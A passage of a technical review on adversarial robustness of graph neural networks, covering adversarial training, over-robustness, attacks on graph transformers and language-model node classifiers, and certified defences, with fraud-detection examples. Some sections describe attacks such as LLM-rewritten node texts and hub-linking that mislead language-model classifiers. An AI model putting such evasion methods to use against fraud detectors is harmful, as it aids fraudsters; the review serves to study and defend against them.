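The gains were much smaller on a citation graph of about 170,000 papers, where every training node has a label and self-training doesn't apply. With 5 per cent of the links changed, adversarial training against LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 54.6 to 55.9 per cent. When the attacker changed 10 per cent of the links with no limit on changes per node, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 50.3 to 48.4 per cent. Training on this graph took about ten seconds per round, so the maximum of 3,000 rounds would take over eight hours.

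Gosch and colleagues trained and tested their models with gradient attacks, mostly from the same family, so a search like EvA's would probably lower some of these accuracies.

The per-node limit also assumes that an attacker can't add or remove links at a node that has only one, because half of one rounds down to zero. But a fraudster with one recorded payment can easily make two more, and earlier tests found such nodes the easiest to mislead. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to choose the best limit and leave the choice to experts on each application.

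Later methods differ in which changes the model trains on. In AdvSynGNN, Fu and colleagues use a training objective that takes the worst case only over changes a trained generator can produce. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks (2025)* notes that adversarial training has mostly been limited to particular datasets and types of GNN. Its method changes the network's hidden representations instead of the links, which makes it easier to apply to different models, but those changes may not correspond to links anyone could add.

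### Enough links can change the right answer

The min-max formula uses the old label $y_i$ for every graph in $\mathcal{B}(G)$. If another class is the better answer for some of those graphs, training on them teaches the model the wrong label. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, from the same group, calls a model over-robust if it was right on the clean graph and keeps its answer after the right answer has changed. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model's answer changes although the right answer has not.

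The study looked for this in artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, A and B. The graphs follow a known rule, which links two nodes with probability $p = 0.63$ per cent if they are in the same class and $q = 0.15$ per cent if they are not. These values give each node about as many links within and between classes as in Cora. The best possible classifier uses the rule and the other nodes' labels to pick the more probable class.

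Its decision can be worked out by hand. If the two classes have equally many nodes, the logarithm of the odds that a node belongs to class A is

$$s + w\,(a - b), \qquad w = \ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)} \approx 1.44$$

where $a$ and $b$ are its numbers of links to each class and $s$ is the evidence from its own features. Each link to class A multiplies the odds of A by about 4.2, and each link to class B divides them by the same number.

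Take a node with two links, both to class A, and features that give no evidence either way.

| Links to class B added | Probability that the node belongs to class A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 5% |

After three added links, class B is the better answer. By this rule, a model that still answers A would be wrong about four times in five.

A node's own features can increase the number of added links needed to change its predicted class. If the average features of the two classes are $K$ standard deviations apart, a node's features add $K^2/2$ on average to the log odds of its true class. At $K = 1.5$ this is about 1.1, which is less than one link contributes, and three added links are still enough to change the prediction for a typical node with two links. At $K = 5$ it is 12.5, and changing the prediction takes eleven added links.

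The study measured how often the best answer changed in the generated graphs when the attacker added links to the other class.

| Links added to each node | $K = 0.5$ | $K = 1.5$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 58.1% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as it already has | 60.0% | 49.1% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it already has | 100% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

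The last row uses Nettack's usual budget. Nettack's degree test wouldn't prevent these changes, because replacing one link within class A and one within class B with two links between the classes leaves every node's degree unchanged.

LR-BCD's limit avoids most of this problem. If all of a node's links lead to its own class, they remain the majority whether an attacker adds links to the other class up to half the node's degree or removes half of the existing links. The limit is less safe for a node with mixed links. If a node has three links to its own class and one to the other, an attacker may add two more to the other class and produce a tie.

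### How over-robust are ordinary networks?

The study tested for over-robustness by linking each node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. The attacker could add as many links as the node already had, and the study measured robustness as the number of changes a model withstood relative to the node's degree. At $K = 0.5$, 30.3 per cent of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. With Nettack, which chooses more harmful links, the figure was 11.4 per cent.

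A GCN is over-robust here partly because it uses the features of a node's neighbours but not their labels. If a neighbour from class B has features typical of class A, the GCN treats the link as evidence for A. Label propagation adds the labels by repeatedly averaging them over neighbours, using the GCN's predictions where labels are unknown. Adding this step lowered the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3 to 20.9 per cent without reducing its accuracy, and often improved its resistance to real attacks. However, the labels of a node's neighbours were largely known in these tests, whereas a bank knows whether an account is fraudulent in only a small share of cases.

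Nobody knows the best possible classifier for a real graph, so the study could only look for similar behaviour in such graphs. In Cora-ML, half of the papers with a single link kept their predicted class even after gaining more than ten links to papers of one other class. The added links again joined papers with similar features. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that one well-chosen link could change the prediction for most nodes in Cora. A GCN can therefore be too sensitive to some links and not sensitive enough to others.

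Ordinary robustness tests can still be useful despite over-robustness. When the attacks were strong, models ranked in the same order whether or not the study accounted for changes in the right answer. When the attacks were weak, the order could change considerably. The study also proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict for a newly added node, if robustness means changing the prediction exactly when the right answer changes.

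### When conduct decides the label

In the generated graphs, a node keeps its class when an attacker adds links. The added links change the best guess about that class, because the best possible classifier treats them as if the original rule had produced them. This assumption fails when people add links to look honest.

Suppose an honest account pays a given shop with probability 0.63 per cent, and a fraudulent one with probability 0.15 per cent. Payments to three shops would multiply the odds that an account is honest by about 74. Now suppose half of all fraudsters pay shops as often as honest customers do, in order to look honest. The same three payments then multiply the odds by just under 2. More payments can't raise the factor above 2, because at least half of fraudsters make them as often as honest customers do. The best classifier here gives little weight to links that anyone can buy,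 so a detector that still flags an account after such payments is not over-robust. The detector can still give full weight to links a fraudster can't easily create, such as regular wages from an established employer.

Whether links define the label also matters for the payment tests by Heijmans and colleagues. In their artificial graphs, rerouting can break the cycle that a label records. Training with the old labels then trains the model to predict a cycle that no longer exists, so some of the gain from adversarial training on these graphs may be over-robustness. This concern doesn't apply to their bank data, where the labels stay correct.

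The min-max formula has another drawback for detectors. It lets the simulated attacker raise the error on any labelled node, so the attacker would link honest accounts to known fraudsters. Training against those changes makes the model give less weight to such links, which are some of its best evidence. A more suitable simulated attacker would only disguise malicious nodes, as in the bank-data tests and in the intrusion detector trained on reassigned benign traffic. The exception is that it could also add links that honest people can't refuse, such as an incoming payment from a fraudster who wants to incriminate them.

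If a criminal takes over an honest customer's account, its profile and old links still look honest, and its new links may be the first sign of the takeover. A model that has learned to keep its prediction when a few links change could miss it. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* suggests label propagation as a defence here, because it uses the known labels of the account's new contacts to judge the account.

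## Do graph transformers and language models depend less on the links?

A message-passing network combines information only along the links in its graph. Among newer models, a graph transformer lets every node use every other node's features, whether or not they are linked, and a language model can classify a node from its text. Both could in principle ignore a false link, but in practice links still influence them.

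### Where links enter a graph transformer

A transformer computes a score $w_{ij}$ for every pair of nodes from their features, using learned weights. It turns the scores into shares of attention,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}}$$

and node $i$'s new representation is an average over all nodes, weighted by these shares. No link appears in this formula, so false links could not affect it, but it would also miss any evidence that the links hold. Designers therefore put the links back in, as in these five models.

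| Model | Where links enter |
|---|---|
| Graphormer | Each node's degree, and the distance between each pair of nodes |
| GRIT | Degrees, and the chance that a short random walk leads from one node to another |
| SAN | The graph's spectrum, and separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs |
| GPS | The graph's spectrum, and message passing alongside attention |
| Polynormer | Early layers in which nodes attend only to their neighbours |

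Graphormer adds a learned number $b_s$ to the attention score of two nodes that are $s$ links apart. Suppose $b_1 = 1$ and $b_3 = -1$. Accounts 1 and 5 in the payment example are three links apart, and a payment between them reduces this to one. Account 5's share of account 1's attention then grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, relative to accounts whose distance has not changed. The payment also brings accounts 2 and 5 one link closer, although account 2 took no part in it. In a large graph, one false link between distant regions can shorten the distances between many pairs of nodes.

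### Attacks adapted to five transformers

PR-BCD needs links whose weight can vary between 0 and 1, but distances and degrees are whole numbers. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2025) adapts these five models to accept fractional links. Each adapted version had to match the real model on ordinary graphs, change smoothly between them, and run efficiently. For Graphormer, a link of weight 0.25 counts as a path of length 4, so a low-weight link rarely shortens a route. A distance of 2.5 gets the average of $b_2$ and $b_3$. GRIT needed almost no adjustment. The researchers ran PR-BCD on the adapted models and tested the resulting changes on the real ones.

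They attacked 50 test graphs from each dataset. One dataset consists of artificial graphs, in which the model has to sort about 117 nodes into six clusters, with only one labelled node in each. In two other datasets, each graph shows who retweeted a news story, and the model has to decide whether the story is fake. In these two, the attacker added retweets by real users taken from other stories. The table shows accuracy before and after the strongest version of the attack on two of the models.

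| | Artificial graphs, 1% of links | Political news, 10% | Celebrity news, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9 → 46.8 | 92.0 → 66.5 | 98.0 → 38.0 |
| SAN | 76.1 → 53.9 | 86.0 → 77.0 | 98.0 → 89.5 |

Under attack, Graphormer did worse than guessing on celebrity news, while a random baseline lowered its accuracy only to 61.5 per cent. GRIT's accuracy fell from 98 to 34.5 per cent on one of the news datasets.

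Transformers were not consistently safer than message-passing networks. On the artificial graphs, they were more accurate than a GCN and two attention networks under small attacks, but they were also more accurate before the attacks. On Reddit threads, all the models lost accuracy in a similar way. On the news data, the GCN was much more robust than some transformers, whose accuracy could halve when the attacker changed 2 per cent of the links. In an average celebrity-news graph, 2 per cent is about one added retweet.

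Global attention may be part of the problem. It lets an added user's features reach every other node in one step, wherever the new link attaches, whereas in a GCN they have to travel along links. The results for SAN, the most robust transformer, are consistent with this explanation. SAN behaved the most like a local network, as its best settings on the two news datasets gave unlinked pairs only 1.4 and 0.4 per cent of the attention.

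The losses on the artificial graphs are harder to interpret because some of the changed links may have altered the right answer. Most of them touched the six labelled nodes, the only evidence of which cluster is which. When the attacker could not change links to those nodes, Graphormer kept 60 per cent accuracy.

The researchers trained the models adversarially by using each batch of training graphs several times in a row, updating both the attack and the weights each time. The GCN gained little, while Graphormer went from one of the most fragile models to far more robust than the adversarially trained GCN, on both news datasets. This training takes a lot of computation because the model has to recompute distances or spectra for every changed graph.

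The graphs in these tests were much smaller than a bank's, averaging between 24 and 131 nodes. With attention over all pairs of nodes, computation usually grows with the square of the number of nodes. Polynormer avoids this by using a form of attention that needs less computation.

### Foundation models and random damage

A graph foundation model learns from many graphs before its owner adapts it to a new one, so it might cope better with a poor graph. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models and seven older methods on graphs with either strong random noise added to the node features or half of the links deleted at random. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in points, on four graphs for some of the methods.

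| | Noisy features | Half the links deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| UniGraph2 (foundation model) | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| GIT (foundation model) | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| OFA (foundation model) | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepWalk (links only) | – | 9.6 |

Pretraining gave no general protection. The ordinary attention network lost less accuracy than GIT and OFA in both tests, and it was more accurate than all three foundation models after losing half its links.

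These tests provide little evidence about attacks, and Guo and colleagues explicitly leave adaptive attacks out of their benchmark. Random deletion leaves a smaller but still representative sample of neighbours. In the plain-average example, a target with 20 fraudulent neighbours scores 0.93, and losing half of them at random lowers this only to 0.86. Adding 20 shops to the original 20 neighbours, however, lowered the score below zero.

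Real graphs show the same difference between missing links and deliberately changed ones. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science, an attention network still classified 76.6 per cent of articles correctly after Guo and colleagues deleted half the links. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, instead used an attack that changed 20 per cent of the links, and an attention network's accuracy fell from 84.4 to about 50 per cent. The two studies used different features and data splits, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

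### Language models as a source of features

In many graphs, each node comes with text, such as an abstract, a product description or a profile. Older GNNs take word counts or similar features of this text as input. A language model can supply features that also reflect the text's meaning, and the GNN processes them in the same way.

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (March 2026) tested three types of GNN with eight ways of producing such features. One of the eight, TAPE, uses GPT-3.5 to write explanations of each text and a smaller language model to convert the text and explanations into features. Another, E5-Large, is a smaller model that converts the text directly. The table shows a GCN's accuracy before the attack and after retraining on a graph in which Metattack had changed 20 per cent of the links.

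| | Simple text features | TAPE | E5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 → 74.6 | 81.7 → 78.0 | 84.4 → 80.6 |
| PubMed | 86.2 → 74.1 | 93.1 → 84.9 | 93.1 → 84.7 |
| Amazon products | 66.0 → 63.8 | 85.9 → 84.3 | 85.0 → 83.2 |
| Papers from 2023 onwards | 57.7 → 51.0 | 74.5 → 71.3 | 73.1 → 70.0 |

The richer features reduced the loss on every graph, by about half on the newest papers. But most of their advantage under attack was already there on clean data, especially on the last two graphs.

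The language models may have seen the older benchmark papers, and even their topics, during their own training, so the researchers included the newer papers. They also trained E5-Large on different shares of the test data. This raised its accuracy, but the relative loss under attack stayed about the same, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the robustness.

The type of GNN also mattered. On PubMed with TAPE features, GraphSAGE lost only 0.4 points to Metattack, while the GCN lost 8.2. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours, so it can still use good text features when the neighbours are misleading. However, all 24 models use links, so the study doesn't show whether the same features would have done better without them.

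The attacks were also fairly weak. The attacker didn't know the victim model, and Lei and colleagues found that Metattack did much less damage on Cora than a simpler heuristic. In their own evasion tests, a plain GCN was still vulnerable when given better text features from the language model RoBERTa, and the attacks cut its accuracy on WikiCS from 84.9 to 31.5 per cent.

Better features helped more when a defence used them to recognise false links. GNNGuard discounts links between dissimilar nodes. With word counts as features, its accuracy on Cora fell from 82.3 to 67.2 per cent under attack. With RoBERTa features, it was 83.6 per cent both before and after the attack. RoBERTa features separate genuine links from false ones better than word counts do, but imperfectly. On a graph of photography products, one threshold removed 80 per cent of the links between different classes but kept only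 40 per cent of those within a class. GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora may therefore have held steady partly because it was using few links. On the clean graph, it was four points less accurate than the GCN.

The March 2026 study found a similar benefit on PubMed from deleting links between dissimilar texts before training. This raised the accuracy of the attacked GCN with TAPE features from 84.9 to 94.2 per cent. That is above the 93.1 per cent it reached on the clean graph, presumably because the filter also removed unhelpful genuine links. The filter made no difference on Cora.

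An informed attacker can again choose links that pass the filter. Lei and colleagues limited the attack to links above a chosen similarity, and GNNGuard did worst when that limit was close to its own threshold.

### Language models that read the neighbours

A language model can also replace the GNN. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on prompts containing a node's text and the texts of up to six neighbours. The model can answer from the node's own text when the neighbours are misleading, and it was much less sensitive to false links than a GCN.

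The prompt includes the neighbours with the most links. Choosing them at random instead lowered accuracy under attack on Cora from 82.4 to 79.1 per cent. But an attacker who knows this rule could link a node to six hubs and push all its genuine neighbours out of the prompt. The study computed its link attacks on a GCN, so none of them exploited the rule.

Some language-model designs depend more on links. LLaGA gives the language model a numerical summary of the node's surroundings instead of the neighbours' texts. Under the same attack on WikiCS, it scored 67 per cent, while the model that reads the texts scored 84 per cent.

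*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) proposes a method that retrieves useful context instead of relying on the supplied neighbourhood. Under the link attack SGA, it was the most accurate method on four graphs, at 56.7 to 84.5 per cent. The comparison doesn't include accuracy without the attack, so it doesn't show how much the attack reduced accuracy.

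### When the attacker also writes the text

Lei and colleagues then attacked the text instead of the links, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the texts of 40 per cent of the test nodes so that each pointed to a different class. The table compares this with changing 20 per cent of the links. The GCN uses word counts. The link attack was designed for this model, so the table exaggerates the GCN's weakness to links.

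| | GCN: clean | Links changed | Text rewritten | Language model: clean | Links changed | Text rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.0 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 82.4 | 75.7 |
| CiteSeer | 73.9 | 54.9 | 60.7 | 76.2 | 71.5 | 43.8 |
| PubMed | 86.8 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 72.3 |
| WikiCS | 81.9 | 20.4 | 78.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 51.5 |
| History books | 82.0 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 64.8 |

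False links barely affected the language model on three of the five graphs, but changes to the text reduced its accuracy far more than the GCN's. On WikiCS, 60 per cent of the articles kept their original text, and these alone would account for about 53 points of accuracy. The model scored 51.5, so it must have misclassified nearly all the rewritten articles. The GCN still classified most of them correctly because it averages each article's text with that of its neighbours.

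Defences against false links had the same weakness. GNNGuard and RUNG were among the models that rewritten text harmed most. A node with false text looks unlike neighbours whose text is unaltered, so these defences discard information from those neighbours that could correct the mistake.

Corrupted training text also hurt the language model more than it hurt most GNNs. When Lei and colleagues replaced the texts of 80 per cent of the training nodes on CiteSeer, the language model's accuracy fell by 25 per cent, while most GNNs lost 5 to 10 per cent. Milder rewriting that keeps the meaning did little harm on its own in the March 2026 study. But when the researchers combined it with Metattack on PubMed, the GCN with E5-Large features lost a further 7.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the GCN with simple features.

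Some of the errors on rewritten papers are debatable, because when the new abstract is on another topic, a model that goes by it is arguably right. But a bot's label stays the same when its profile changes.

Lei and colleagues also propose a model, SFT-auto, that tries to detect which source is false. They train a language model on ordinary examples, on examples labelled "text_attacked" whose text comes from another class, and on examples with no text of their own. If a node's text looks false, the model ignores it and classifies the node from its neighbours. If at least half the neighbours are dissimilar to the node, the model keeps the text and drops the dissimilar neighbours. SFT-auto resisted the two attacks more evenly than any other model they tested.

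Both checks look for disagreement between a node and its neighbours. A fraudster who writes a false profile and opens several new accounts with matching profiles would create no such disagreement. Lei and colleagues did test injected papers with generated text, but they designed that attack for word counts. Under it, a GCN using word counts fell to 59.3 per cent on Cora, while a GCN with RoBERTa features still scored 85.4 per cent. That result doesn't show what would happen if the attacker wrote text to mislead the language model.

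Stronger node features therefore help most when the attacker can change links but not features. This is true of published papers but not of social media profiles, which the account's owner writes and can change more easily than a history of payments. For a bank or a platform, the useful features are those the account's owner can't write, such as a verified identity or the age of the account.

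## What can be proved when some links may be false?

A failed attack may only mean that the search was poor, so attacks alone can't show that a model is safe. A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same on every graph an attacker could produce within a stated budget.

The plain-average example is small enough to certify by hand. If no account has a value below −1, the worst single change still leaves the target's score at 0.125, so its flag is certified for a budget of one change. It is not certified for a budget of two, since hiding its links to both fraudulent partners removes the flag. The certificate also depends on the assumption that no account is below −1, because a single link to an account at −6 would remove the flag.

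Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly and whose predictions have a certificate for a given number of link changes. If a model's certified accuracy is 60 per cent at five changes and the best known attack with five changes leaves its accuracy at 70 per cent, the worst possible attack with five changes would leave it between 60 and 70 per cent. A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a model that misses a fraudster can have a certificate for that wrong answer.

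### Bounding the worst case for a particular model

The first certificates for GNNs against link changes relied on the mathematics of one type of model. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, studied models based on personalised PageRank. In these models, a neural network first gives every node preliminary class scores from its own features. The model then imagines a walker who starts at the target node $t$. At each step, the walker either follows a random link or jumps back to $t$. The final scores are averages of the preliminary scores, weighted by the share of time $\pi_t(v)$ that the walker spends at each node $v$. The lead of class $y$ over a rival class $c$ is therefore

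$$m(t) = \sum_v \pi_t(v)\,\big(H_{v,y} - H_{v,c}\big)$$

where $H$ holds the preliminary scores. An attacker who changes links can only redirect the walker. If the lead stays positive against every rival on the worst permitted graph, the prediction has a certificate.

The owner marks each link, or possible link, as fixed or fragile, and limits the number of changes at each node. The algorithm starts from any setting of the fragile links and calculates how much the walker's route from each node favours the rival. At each node, it then changes the permitted links that help the rival most, and repeats this until no change helps the rival further. This finds the exact worst case, so any node without a certificate is provably vulnerable. With 10,000 fragile links, the algorithm took a few seconds.

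Adding a limit on the total number of changes makes the exact problem NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore calculated a lower bound on the lead. A positive bound still proves that the prediction is stable, but a negative one does not show whether it is. In their tests, making the walker jump back more often increased the number of nodes with a certificate and lowered accuracy by at most half a point.

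*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers message-passing networks that combine neighbours by a sum, an average or a maximum. It expresses the trained network and the permitted changes to the graph as constraints, and a solver checks whether any permitted graph lets another class score at least as high as the predicted one. The solver starts with only the last layer and rough limits on its inputs. If no other class can match the predicted one even within those limits, the prediction is proved robust to the permitted changes, and the solver doesn't have to consider the many nodes further away.

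They tested this method on fraud graphs from Amazon and Yelp, among others. Most of the predictions they checked failed at small budgets, and networks that average over neighbours were the most vulnerable. A single added link made one fraudulent Amazon account look benign. When Liu and colleagues let only one node feature vary, the length of the username, from 1 to 10, the averaging network's prediction could change for 29.1 per cent of nodes. A certificate that covers only links would not rule out errors caused by feature changes.

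The computation grows quickly with the number of fragile links. For this reason, when links can be added, Liu and colleagues let the attacker choose only from a sample of possible partners for each node, and their proofs do not cover links to other partners. They note that a newer verifier, RobLight, is faster but handles only link changes.

### Randomised smoothing

According to *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020), the earlier certificates against link changes applied only to PageRank-based models or to GCNs. Randomised smoothing works with any model, because it uses only the model's answers:

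1. Make many random copies of the graph. In each copy, delete every existing link with probability $p_-$ and add every missing link with probability $p_+$.
2. Classify the target node in each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) explains why this allows a proof. Some random copies of the clean graph are identical to random copies of the attacked graph, and the model must give the same answer on identical copies.

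The calculation is simplest when the copies only lose links ($p_+ = 0$). Suppose the model answers "fraud" in a share $q$ of the clean graph's copies, and an attacker adds $r$ links. With probability $p_-^r$, a copy of the attacked graph loses all the false links and is indistinguishable from a copy of the clean one. The share of "fraud" answers is therefore at least $p_-^r\,q$, even if the model gives the wrong answer in every other copy. With $p_- = 0.9$ and $q = 0.95$, this bound is 0.505 for six added links and 0.454 for seven, so the majority answer is guaranteed to stay "fraud" with up to six added links.

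For removed links, similar reasoning gives a share of at least $1 - (1-q)/p_-^r$. With the same numbers, the answer stays the same after up to 21 removals. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, point out that this can be the more useful guarantee, because the graph in a bank's records may already contain false links, and removing them would give the true graph. If the smoothed model answers "fraud" in 95 per cent of the copies of the recorded graph, and at most 21 of the recorded links are false, it would give the same answer on the true graph.

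A high deletion rate makes the guarantee larger but discards most of the links the model could use as evidence. At a rate of 0.9, an account with ten links keeps one on average, so the model must rely mostly on the account's own record.

Adding links at random needs a much lower rate than deleting them, because a graph has far more missing links than existing ones. Earlier methods used one rate for both. On Cora-ML, adding 1 per cent of the missing links would give each node about 28 random links, compared with about six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore set the two rates separately. In one experiment, they deleted 40 per cent of existing links but added only 0.002 per cent of missing ones, so about one node in 17 gained a link.

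Their guarantees are statistical because they estimated the share of each answer from a million random copies. Each certificate holds with 99 per cent confidence and applies to the smoothed model, not the original GNN. They concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to link changes, and that robustness to added links was the hardest to certify.

Smoothing can also give guarantees against poisoning. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) treat training and prediction as one process and train a separate model on each random copy of the graph, which takes far more computing. They also show that attackers can use certificates to find the weakest nodes.

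### Groups of links that vote

Partition-and-vote gives a guarantee without random sampling. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* describes how a method from image classification carries over to links:

1. Assign every link to one of $k$ groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the identity or features of the link's two nodes into a number.
2. Train one model per group. Each model sees all the nodes, features and training labels but only its own group's links.
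3. Let every model vote on the class of each node.

The hash function assigns each link to a group independently of the others, so adding or removing a link changes only one group's data. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model trained twice on the same data gives the same answers. One changed link can then change at most one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on an account, and "fraud" beats "benign" by 31 to 19. An attacker does the most damage by switching votes from "fraud" to "benign", and each switch shortens the lead by two. After five changed links the count is 26 to 24, and after six it is 25 to 25. If ties go to "fraud", the prediction tolerates six changed links. If ties go to "benign", it tolerates five. In general, a prediction of class $c$ with $n_c$ votes tolerates

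$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ wins a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker may know the hash function, the models and the whole graph. Replacing one link with another counts as two changes, because the old and new links may lie in different groups.

Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee covers at most half as many link changes as there are groups, so covering more changes means using more groups and training more models.

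### New accounts with any number of links

If the groups are made up of links, an injected account that makes 30 payments counts as 30 changes. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, avoid this in one version of their method, PGNNCert. They split every link into two one-way links and put all of a node's outgoing links in the same group. In every other group, the node receives messages but sends none, so it can't influence other nodes there. A new account therefore changes at most one vote, however many links it has. However, a changed link between two existing accounts can now affect two groups, so it counts twice. By contrast, the smoothing guarantee in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* holds only if each new node has a limited number of links.

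With 60 groups on Cora-ML, PGNNCert's clean accuracy was 67.5 per cent, and its certified accuracy was 58.8 per cent at a budget of 25 changes. When Li and colleagues attacked it with Metattack, it still classified 66.1 per cent of the nodes correctly after 40 changes. Metattack wasn't designed against a voting defence, so this shows only that a standard attack did little damage.

The guarantees were weaker for whole graphs. On a set of protein graphs with two classes, where guessing would be right about half the time, the link-based version had a certified accuracy of 52 per cent at five changes and 26 per cent at ten.

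*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses the same voting idea against evasion. A trained model classifies the target once with each group of links, and each answer counts as a vote. In this version, a changed link between existing nodes affects at most one vote for a given target, even when the groups are made up of nodes. Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70 per cent at 200 changed links.

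### Too few links in each group

Tolerating 200 changed links takes at least 400 votes, one from the model for each group of links. Li and Wang's version of Cora-ML has 2,995 papers and 8,416 links, so each of 400 groups would have about 21 links, which could touch at most 42 papers. For nearly all papers, a group's model would therefore have only the paper itself to work from.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* identifies this sparsity as the main obstacle on graphs. The original method works well on images because image datasets are large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so splitting them into 1,000 groups still leaves 50 in each. Splitting Cora-ML into more than about 50 groups leaves almost no connections in each. The study's version of Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, so each of 50 groups would have about 160 links, and at least 88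 per cent of the papers in a typical group would have none.

A model without links is in effect the feature-only baseline, whose certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at any budget of link changes. A voting model is useful only at budgets where its certified accuracy is higher than the baseline's. The table compares the two. APPNP is a PageRank-based model of the kind described above.

| | Feature-only baseline | GCN | APPNP |
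|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

On CiteSeer, the baseline beat the GCN even without an attack. On Cora-ML, plain voting did worse than the baseline with more than about 30 groups. In a re-test on Li and colleagues' data splits, PGNNCert with 60 groups stayed below the baseline on every dataset. Its guarantees are valid, but an owner worried only about false links would do better to ignore the links.

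### Adding synthetic links to each group

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* introduces ST-GPA, which adds synthetic links to make up for the missing ones. In each group, it trains a GNN on the few real links, then links pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently puts in the same class. A second GNN, trained on the real and synthetic links together, casts the group's vote. The synthetic links in a group depend only on that group's real links and on features and labels that the method assumes are clean, so one false link still changes at most one vote.

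This allows many more groups. With 800 groups, each has about ten real links in Cora-ML, and the voting model's clean accuracy was still about 76 per cent. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the model can beat the baseline's 74 per cent there by at most about two points. PubMed leaves more room for improvement because its links add more to accuracy.

The method relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60 per cent of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70 per cent did. A fraud graph with many camouflage links may have a lower percentage. Computing time is another limit. On a citation graph of 169,000 papers, processing one group took 68 seconds with as many synthetic links as real ones, so processing 800 groups one after another would take about 15 hours. Useful certificates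 usually need more synthetic links than that.

The voting model may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. An attack computed on an ordinary GCN barely reduced the voting model's accuracy, but nobody has yet designed an adaptive attack for this kind of vote.

### What the budgets mean for a bank or a platform

Bahi notes that certificates cover only restricted attacks and modest budgets. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, fraud gangs added an average of 52 articles to the news graph. If each added article can change one group's vote, a defence needs at least 104 groups to withstand 52 of them.

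Dividing the links of a sparse citation graph into 104 groups would leave almost none in each. The news graph is much denser, so each group would keep four or five links per article, about as many as the whole Cora graph has per article. Voting might therefore suit dense fraud graphs better than the citation graphs on which researchers mostly test it. But the links would still have to help the classifier, and camouflage makes them less useful.

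An evasion budget for one account has to cover only the changes near that account, while a poisoning budget has to cover all attackers' changes to the training graph combined. IBM's smallest simulated bank dataset has about 5,000 illicit payments. Rerouting a tenth of them would count as about 1,000 changes, since each rerouting removes one link and adds another. A defense with 800 groups can tolerate at most 400 changes.

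Certificates can also be too cautious. Most count a link between two strangers as one change, although no fraudster can create it. Separating fixed links from fragile ones helps. For example, a bank could treat wages from established employers as fixed and payments to shops as fragile, and then prove more about the attacks its customers could actually carry out.

A larger budget isn't always better, because a model that is certain to keep its answer after 25 added links could miss the signs that a criminal has taken over an account.
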